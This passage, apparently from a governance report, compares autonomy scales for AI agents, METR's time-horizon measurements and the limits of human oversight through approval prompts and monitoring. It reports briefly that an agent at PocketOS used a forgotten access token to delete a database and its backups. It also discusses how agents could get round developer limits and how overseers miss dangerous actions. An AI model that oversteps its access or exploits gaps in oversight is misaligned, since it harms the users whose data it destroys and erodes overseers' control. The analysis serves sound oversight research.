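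The definition of "user" is a bigger problem for a regulator. The user can be a person or another AI agent, because the scale also has to cover systems where agents delegate to each other. An agent that waits for approval before every action could be at L1 even if the approver is another agent and no person is watching. A law that relied on these levels to guarantee human involvement would have to require a human user.

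The labels can confuse people too. "Consultant" describes the user at L3 of this scale, but the AI at level 2 of an older scale that Lassiter and Bent compare with it. They also cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels in certificates that cap an agent's autonomy. A third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit evaluator or a company, would issue them. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the results matched the case, it would certify the agent at that level for a particular model, set of prompts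 and tools, and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

In one suggested test, the tester first runs the agent on benchmark tasks without help. If the agent reaches a set success rate, it counts as L5. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes.

This test could lead an issuer to certify an agent at the wrong level. Suppose a developer builds an unreliable agent that accepts advice but never has to wait for it. The agent fails the test alone, passes once a tester advises it, and is rated L3. In use, it would carry on without consulting anyone and make more mistakes than an agent that had earned an L5. The issuer would also need to test whether the agent stops when nobody answers.

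Certificates would be most useful where the developer controls the settings. A deployer who can switch off the approvals can turn a certified L4 agent into something close to L5. Renewal also depends on somebody noticing a change, and nobody at PocketOS would have applied for a new certificate because of an access token they had forgotten.

A lower autonomy level may not mean a lower risk. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money on its own with an L4 agent that can do so once a user clicks "approve". A company safety framework that tests only what agents can complete alone might rate the L4 agent as much safer, though the risks are similar.

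### The organisation's permission

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil use two scales, one for an agent's technical ability and one for the autonomy the organisation allows it.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns results when called | Executes one bounded task when a person invokes it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Recommends, while people carry out every action |
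| 3 | Plans, calls tools and completes tasks that people define | Executes multi-step work under supervision, with approval, reversible actions or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving individual steps |
| 5 | Runs whole operations, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Makes and executes decisions within set policies, without intervention |

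A flowchart connects the scales. Reviewers first assess capability, and a C3 agent can have at most A3. They then use the company's existing questionnaires to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, they consider less autonomy. If it is still too high at A1, the process ends and the application needs a redesign.

The company has applied this to a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. A supervisor agent passes requests to four specialised agents. When someone asks the system to "find and fix data gaps", one agent locates the gaps, another reads the job logs to find the cause, and the system then starts a repair job. Each specialist is at C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents turn a goal into a plan and carry it out. A reviewer who assessed each agent separately would therefore have set the ceiling too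 low.

ExxonMobil runs the system at A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data pipelines, reduce data quality without anyone noticing or waste computing power, so a person monitors results and approves consequential actions. Zheng and colleagues think A3 is safe enough because people can check the output against reliable data, each specialist takes only three or four steps at a time, and repairs are reversible. The system also limits repeated loops, keeps an audit trail that can't be altered and passes the user's identity to each tool. They also consider A2 workable, where the system would recommend repairs and people would make them. The company could move between the two levels without reassessing the system's capability.

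These reasons are sensible, but reversibility can't fully replace supervision, because it protects the company only if somebody notices the damage in time. If a repair job damages data without anyone noticing and other systems use that data for a month, restoring the original table won't undo the decisions people made in the meantime.

A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers with about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is at C3, but the company allows it only A2. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source, interpreting them often takes an engineer's judgment, and the wrong equipment is hard to remove once it is installed in a well.

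### A scale that dips

A higher level among ExxonMobil's allowed levels doesn't always give an agent more power to act. At A1 an agent may execute a task when someone invokes it, while at A2 it may only advise. For example, an invoice agent at A1 could send a payment when an officer pressed a button, but at A2 it could only draft the payment for the officer to send.

This matters because the flowchart treats A1 as the safest option. If reviewers found the oil field system too risky at A2 and moved it down to A1, they could be giving a system that only advises permission to act. The numbering makes more sense as a scale of scope, from a single task to supporting a decision and then to a whole workflow. The difficulty arises with capable agents rather than the simplest systems, because a C1 model that labels images has little power to act anyway.

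Zheng and colleagues justify A1's low position by arguing that an error affects only one invocation and the person who started it can correct it directly. That holds for a wrong image label, but it would not have held at PocketOS, where a single call deleted the database and its backups.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale that avoids this. An agent at A0 only observes. At A1 it can recommend but can't itself cause a consequential effect, at A2 it can act after approval, and at A3 it can act alone within set limits. At A4 it can also delegate limited authority to other agents. ExxonMobil could get much the same result by swapping its two lowest levels, or by barring irreversible actions at A1. In the meantime, "A2" in a contract that didn't name the scale could mean an agent that never acts or one that acts after approval.

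### The place in a workflow

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, approaches the problem from military procurement. If a defence department orders "agentic capabilities" without defining them, vendors can deliver very different products and all meet the requirement. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* compares definitions from leading firms and finds that they differ on seven features:

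- how autonomously the system acts
- whether it needs a large language model
- whether it learns from feedback
- whether it has memory
- whether it plans and reasons
- whether it works with people or other systems
- whether it perceives its environment

Autonomy is the only feature that all the firms require, but they disagree about what it includes. IBM and OpenAI don't count chatbots as agents, while McKinsey describes a customer service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. Lassiter and Bent find a subtler difference between OpenAI, which emphasises completing tasks independently for the user, and Anthropic, which emphasises a model directing its own process and use of tools.

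CSIS connects such disagreements to three views of agency. On the internalist view, agency is a property of the technical system, so a regulator would test the model and add technical safeguards. On the embodied view, agency can't be separated from interaction with an environment, so testers would try an underwater vehicle in real currents and certify the conditions in which it is safe. On the relational view, agency arises from how technology, people and institutions fit together, so evaluators of a military planning system would assess the quality of its plans and also, for instance, whether junior officers feel able to question them.

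CSIS prefers the relational view for defence, though it would keep the others for particular jobs. Its taxonomy has six questions:

- Where does the system sit in the organisation's decision-making? It might generate options, route information or execute decisions.
- What can it start on its own, and what needs human approval?
- Does it work in a team with people, with other agents or with both?
- Who is responsible when it acts?
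- How do design and workflow decisions made at different times shape its output?
- Which human routines does it disrupt, and how?

This taxonomy mostly classifies an organisation's arrangements, although CSIS calls it "capability-based". If a company replaced the model in its invoice agent with a far more capable one and changed nothing else, all six answers could stay the same. If two companies bought identical agents, but one used them to draft payments and the other let them make payments, the answers would differ. Even the question about what an agent can start on its own is ambiguous, since a manager might answer it from the company's policy without checking the agent's credentials.

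Classifying arrangements is still worthwhile, because asking who is responsible would expose a gap in assignment, where nobody clearly holds a duty. An L4 or C4 rating would not show that gap. But CSIS wants vendors to supply "agent capability sheets" that place their products in the agreed categories. A vendor can list an agent's tools but can't know which officer will answer for a mistake or whose routines will change, so the buyer would have to complete much of the sheet. CSIS also recommends the most rigorous testing for "high-autonomy" agents connected to critical systems, but the six open questions don't determine where high autonomy begins.

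### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers would use autonomy levels to decide what developers may build. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. A "router" chooses between paths that a developer wrote, and a tool-calling system chooses a function and its inputs. A multi-step agent also decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

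They argue that people give up more control at each level and that the risks grow as they do so. They examined how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. For some, such as efficiency, they found possible gains as well as losses. For privacy, safety and security, they concluded that risk rises with autonomy. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around such a block that the developer never considered. They saw no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify this risk, and preferred semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control.

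They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

How much the argument would prohibit depends on which definition of full autonomy applies. Mitchell and colleagues define it in their introduction as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and executing new code. Ordinary coding agents routinely do that, including those that ask permission before every command. The introduction's narrower definition is much easier to defend because it covers only agents that can escape the limits people set.

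The evidence that risk rises with autonomy is also limited. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product claims, surveys and news articles, but did not measure how often agents cause harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 documented incidents and finds 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy. More autonomy changed the form each failure took. This doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion, because the same kind of failure may do more damage when nobody is there to stop it, and incident databases don't record how many agents ran without trouble. But it suggests that keeping autonomy low won't eliminate any of the 12 kinds of failure.

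The most serious reply is that the remedy, a semi-autonomous agent, is safer only if the person in control can use that control well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that human involvement is often impractical because decisions happen too quickly, and that people tend to trust AI systems more than they should. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom co-wrote the 2025 paper, argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills and attention that people need to supervise it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares workplace agents that replace people with those that assist them. Loss of human skill accounts for 21.3% of its risk scenarios, and 97% of those come from agents that assist. These are scenarios, not recorded harms, but they make semi-autonomy look less like a safe default.

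Feng and colleagues add two situations where an L5 agent may be justified. The material may be so complex that a user's interventions introduce errors, or the agent may work in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world. The second is more convincing if the environment really is closed, because it doesn't depend on the agent being right.

None of this shows that full autonomy is safe. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want better support for human overseers, and they reject the idea that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at points chosen according to risk and reversibility, and approve fewer actions once an agent has proved reliable. This seems more workable than banning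 agents that write code, but there is still a strong case for banning agents that can remove their own limits and take irreversible actions outside a sandbox.

### One coding agent on all the scales

In this example, a company lets a coding agent work in one project folder. Given a goal, the agent plans the work, writes and runs code, and saves each change in version control. An engineer can watch and interrupt it, and the agent must ask before installing software or using the network. The table places the agent on each scale, including the autonomy grades of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

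| Scale | What it classifies | The coding agent's place |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much the agent does alone | A.4: it works alone in the folder, and the engineer oversees the rest |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's designed role | L4: the engineer is an approver |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | Technical ability | C4: it plans and completes work from a goal |
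| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | The organisation's permission | A3: the engineer supervises, and version control makes changes reversible |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* | Power to cause consequential effects | A3 inside the folder, A2 outside it |
| CSIS | Place in the organisation | No level: it executes development work, and the company must still name who is responsible |
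| Mitchell and colleagues | Control over the program's flow | Top level, because it writes and runs new code |

If the company made the agent ask before every command, its level would fall on the scale of user roles, but it would remain C4 and at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. If an engineer accidentally left a password for the live database in the project folder, and the network restriction didn't cover the connection, the agent could delete customer records, even though its designed role, technical ability and official permission wouldn't have changed. ExxonMobil's reviewers would no longer have good grounds for A3, because version control can't restore a deleted database, but they wouldn't know this until somebody found the password.

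## Measuring an agent's capability and autonomy

An agent's grade is useful in a law or contract only if different assessors would agree on it and it is still accurate when someone relies on it. Assessors can test an agent, read its code, or ask experts or another AI model to rate it. Testing is the most developed method, but it mostly measures capability.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

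METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do. Its time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggested task length as a practical measure of goal complexity, and METR's figures are the obvious ones to use for this.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

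They timed professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. Each task's length was the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks without timings, researchers estimated the length. They then ran each agent about eight times per task, counted each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results:

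*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the task's length. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. The fit gives two numbers for each agent: *β*, how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon *h* of four hours and a *β* of 0.7, using logarithms to base 2. A one-hour task is a quarter as long as the horizon, so the logarithms differ by 2 and the probability of success *p* is σ(1.4), or about 80%. For a 16-hour task, *p* is σ(−1.4), or about 20%. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore about one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

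An agent's time horizon can't be used as a measure of its autonomy. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works alone for four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. The 45-minute runs that Anthropic recorded measure how long agents actually worked, and its usage study also found that people grant models less autonomy than the models could handle.

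An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company can't tell from the horizon which group its own work would fall into.

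An agent that got half of its invoice payments wrong would be too unreliable to use. In a January post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) notes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, more than the original suite had in total.

### The figures for late 2026

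In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and the best models were solving most of the suite. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper bound on what the model could do.

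Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

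The new suite includes much longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the old suite's 228 tasks also lacked a valid measured time, so METR used an expert's estimate. Timing several professionals on a task that takes a week or more is slow and expensive, so the use of estimates is understandable, but it makes "a working week" a rough figure.

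*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much errors in the human times matter. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is much less sensitive and changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

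This makes time horizons better for tracking progress than for deciding whether a model meets a legal threshold. After enlarging its task suite in January, METR (2026) reported that its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models were the same. A rule covering models with horizons of at least three hours would have excluded GPT-5 in 2025 and included it a few months later. In March, METR (2026) described a statistical correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

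Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. A 15-minute threshold would therefore separate agents of nearly equal ability. A regulator could still use broad bands, such as minutes, hours and weeks, as long as no drastic consequences depended on the exact boundary.

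### What a long horizon leaves open

Most of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at and operating a computer screen. By that ratio, an agent with a ten-hour horizon in programming would have a horizon of six to 15 minutes on screen work. An invoice agent that has to click through a supplier's website might therefore have a much shorter horizon than the one reported for its model.

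Agents also do worse on ordinary company work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's.

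Part of that gap may come from whose work was timed. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers did. If that ratio held more widely, a task rated at 40 hours would take an experienced employee between about two and eight hours. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a horizon as a measure of the work an agent can take over in a particular office, but it doesn't show that METR's trend is wrong.

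A more basic problem for governance is that harmful actions can take very little time. A skilled person with the access token can delete a database in a minute, so even an agent with a modest time horizon could have done what the PocketOS agent did. A long horizon matters more for dangers that require sustained work, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

METR also tests a model in a scaffold it has chosen and adjusted to bring out the model's abilities. That is the right way to find out what a model could do, but a company's agent has different tools and access. The time horizon is evidence about the model, which is one component of that agent, so somebody still has to grade the agent as a whole.

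Test results alone are becoming less decisive. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this partly on one demanding test and partly on a questionnaire and a researcher interview at Anthropic. An assessor without that access might not reach the same conclusion.

### Reading the code

An agent's autonomy depends heavily on how its developer built the scaffold, so an assessor can learn something about that autonomy without running the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores impact and oversight from an agent's orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that coordinates models, tools and people. The paper's later version explains that this avoids much of the cost and risk of giving an agent tasks and watching what it does.

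Researchers demonstrated code inspection on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, and on selected applications. AutoGen suits inspection because developers write many of the relevant choices into the code. In earlier versions, for example, one setting controls whether an agent asks a person for input at every turn, only when it is about to stop, or never. Another controls whether the code the agent writes runs inside a container, which limits what that code can reach. An assessor could compare thousands of applications on such settings, which would be impractical with live tests.

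Code inspection could also catch an agent that accepts advice but never waits for it, because the code would normally show whether the program pauses until somebody answers. The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for autonomy certificates could miss such an agent.

An inspector would find it much harder to learn from the code what a credential allows. At PocketOS, an inspector might have seen a coding agent assigned to a test environment, but the hosting provider held the record of how broad the access token's permissions were. Some tools run on other companies' servers, so the inspector can see the request but not what happens next. Agents that write new code add actions that didn't exist at the time of the inspection. The code also doesn't show whether anyone reads the approval prompts.

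The demonstration shows that people can score code in this way. Testing whether a high score predicts more harm or less human control in practice would require records of what the scored agents later did.

### Whether raters agree

Most of the other schemes rely on somebody's judgment. No published study seems to have measured how often independent reviewers agree when they place the same agents on any of these scales. This is a serious omission because the scales might be used to decide which agents need outside validation or a board's approval.

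Claude 3.5 Sonnet has two possible efficacy grades, and the transaction agent's score seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' own rubric. If the people who design a scale can apply it inconsistently, a busy compliance team probably will too.

Such a study wouldn't be difficult, but it should report more than the percentage of agents on which reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers each put 80 of 100 agents in a high tier and 20 in a lower one, and they agree on 74. If they had assigned the tiers at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

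κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case, chance-corrected agreement is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A scale that puts nearly everything in one tier can therefore look reliable when it isn't. For scales with five levels, a weighted version of the measure can count a disagreement between levels 1 and 5 as worse than one between 3 and 4.

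Reviewers can also agree on a wrong grade. If two of them work from the same form and it omits a forgotten access token, both will miss the token. A better study would have some reviewers grade from a shared file and others investigate the agent independently. The difference between the groups would show how much the grade depends on what the developer disclosed.

AI models could rate far more agents than people can, much as Claude classified tool calls for Anthropic. But a model may be consistent because it repeats the same mistake, so its ratings still need to be compared with those of people who know the system. Models may also be unreliable when their judgments can't be checked automatically. Faisal reports that in METR's new tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though rating an agent against a clear rubric may be easier.

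### When a grade expires

An accurate grade can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. A company might grade its invoice agent when it can only read invoices and draft payments. A month later, a developer connects it to the bank. Then someone gives it a memory, so a false instruction in one invoice can affect how it handles the next. They also raise the limit on how many steps it can take, which leaves more room for error. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and the agent never corrected itself, all the steps in a 100-step run would be right only 37% of the time.

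The person best placed to notice depends on what has changed.

| Change | What it can alter | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Technical ability and behaviour | The provider; also the deployer, if updates aren't automatic |
| New tool or broader credential | The actions open to the agent | The developer who added it, if it was deliberate |
| New or fuller memory | How the agent responds to the same request | Anyone who repeats the earlier tests |
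| Higher limit on steps or time | The goals it can pursue and the errors it can accumulate | Whoever raised the limit |
| New use or department | The harm a mistake can do | The manager who assigned the work |
| Change to an outside service | Whether an action is reversible | The supplier |
| Approver stops reading | Actual human control, with the designed level unchanged | Possibly nobody |

Repeating a full evaluation after each of these changes isn't realistic. METR needs at least one to two weeks and about 1,000 runs to measure a time horizon. It would make more sense for the provider to test each new model thoroughly and for the deployer to check tools, credentials and limits whenever they change. An agent that gains the ability to take an irreversible action, such as sending payments, should get a new grade before anyone uses it for real work.

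Software can detect some of these changes. A company could store the agent's model version, tool list, permissions and limits with its grade, and block the agent whenever its current settings differ. That would catch the new bank connection, but not a password left in a project folder or an officer who approves everything. To catch those, somebody has to search periodically for what the agent can actually reach, and test whether its approver spots a planted error.

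A grade can be out of date on the day a model is released. METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 date from September 23 and concern an early snapshot, while Anthropic released the model on November 9. The provider knows what changed in between, and the deployer knows which tools the deployer has since connected. Unless a contract or rule requires them to share this information, neither can be sure the grade still applies.

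## Human oversight as agents act for longer and in greater numbers

A common answer to worries about an agent is to put a person in charge of it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. The protection this gives depends on what the person has to do, and there are five main possibilities. The last column of the table uses Feng and colleagues' levels, from L1 (the user as operator) to L5 (the user as observer). The limits in that column are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

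| Form of oversight | Information needed | Time needed | Skill needed | Authority needed | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | What each action will do | Seconds or minutes per action, all day | Spotting a bad action among routine ones | To refuse any action | Above L2, as actions become too numerous |
| Approving risky actions | Which actions are risky | Several minutes per decision | Judging consequences | To refuse despite a deadline | At L5, or earlier if the sorting misses risks |
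| Watching and interrupting | A live view of the work | Continuous attention | Following the work at the agent's speed | To pause or redirect the agent | Around L4, as runs outlast attention |
| Setting limits in advance | The agent's access and likely failures | Hours before use, then upkeep | Technical and domain knowledge | To restrict access | At any level, if the agent can get round the limits |
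| Stopping the system | A sign that something is wrong | Less than the harm takes | Knowing which control to use | To halt work without asking a manager | At any level, if the harm is faster than the person |

### Approving every action

Suppose an invoice agent takes 400 actions a day and an officer spends 30 seconds reviewing each one. The officer would need 200 minutes a day to review one agent, 10 hours to review three, and more than 33 hours to review ten.

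People under this kind of load can review faster, but they let more unwanted actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 59.6% of the ones that overreached. At that pace, one person would need almost nine hours to review the ten invoice agents' actions.

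A rare dangerous action among many routine ones seems even harder to catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

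The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and Anthropic published the result to promote a feature that replaces these prompts. Real users may well do better than 13.6%. But they approve 97% of permission prompts, while rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, though it does make refusing unusual.

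Some approval prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 problem reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

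### Approving only some actions

An officer who can't review everything can check a random sample or only the actions that look risky. Suppose 40 of the ten agents' 4,000 daily actions, or 1%, are harmful. Reviewing a 10% sample takes the officer 200 minutes. Suppose also that software flags 200 actions as risky, including 36 of the 40 harmful ones, and the officer reviews these in 100 minutes. The table shows how many harmful actions the officer would stop before they ran. The 60% and 14% columns roughly match Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers.

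| Actions reviewed | Review time | Stopped by a perfect reviewer | Stopped at a 60% catch rate | Stopped at a 14% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 2,000 minutes | 40 | 24 | 6 |
| Random 400 | 200 minutes | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Flagged 200 | 100 minutes | 36 | 22 | 5 |

Even a perfect reviewer who checks a random 10% sample would miss about 36 of the 40 mistakes. Sampling is still a good way to learn whether the agents make mistakes, because that reviewer would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. It also works for an error that an agent repeats all day. But a single fraudulent payment has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample.

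Reviewing the flagged actions is far more effective and takes half the time, but it depends on what the software flags, and nobody sees the four harmful actions it missed. The company could also let the software block whatever it flags. That would stop all 36 of the harmful actions it flagged without relying on the officer's attention, but would also block 164 harmless ones.

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, replacing most approval prompts. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the commands that the check missed, so also requiring a person's approval would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison agrees that the check is better than constant approvals but points out that it still missed 11%.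 That is a lot if one of those commands wipes a database, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

This advice is practical if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates. The ten invoice agents would then take about 32 irreversible actions a day, and the officer could spend ten minutes on each in a little over five hours. But these actions are hard to recognise, because a command to delete something doesn't show whether a separate backup exists.

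Risk-based approval also fails when no single action is risky. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that take many low-stakes actions whose combined effects are severe. Anthropic's vending machine agent lost money this way. A cap on total losses would probably have exposed the problem sooner than a review of individual sales.

### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic's February study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, shows how people supervise agents when the choice is left to them. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions, which it could follow from start to finish, and a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, which it could examine only individually. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking Claude's classifications by hand against the underlying data.

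The median turn, from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 45 minutes or longer. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approvals in roughly 20% of their sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

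Anthropic's interpretation is that people learn to supervise agents better, letting them work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. Another possible explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found signs of both. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents, but 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time and 20.6% approved them by default.

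The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also counted interruptions per turn, and experienced users may have longer turns. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt led to about 12 actions in expert sessions and five in novice ones. Expertise there means knowledge of the task, not experience with the tool. But if experienced users' turns were as long as experts' and new users' as short as novices', interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75 as users gained experience.

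Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may just be people finding the setting to change that.

The tool calls show a similar pattern. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The lower figure doesn't prove neglect, since nobody can sensibly approve every step of writing a compiler, but it means that people were least involved where mistakes are often hardest to find.

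The study can't settle which interpretation is right because Anthropic counted how often people stepped in, but not how many errors they missed. The evidence that people stop reading approval prompts is strong, and nobody has yet shown that watching and interrupting makes up for it. Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval of every action, a position that suits its products but also fits the evidence. Its case for watching and interrupting would be stronger if it planted harmless errors in real sessions and reported how many users noticed.

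There is some evidence that human supervision can help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. They also found the work more demanding and missed some of the agent's actions while switching between its written plan and the live screen. Ending a short shopping task at the first surprise makes sense, but few people would do the same after an agent had worked for three hours.

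### Checking finished work

Many people supervise agents mostly by checking the result. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this can't reliably catch agents' errors, and recent experiments largely support them.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, and for 79% of the ones they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

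Participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks couldn't have found the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

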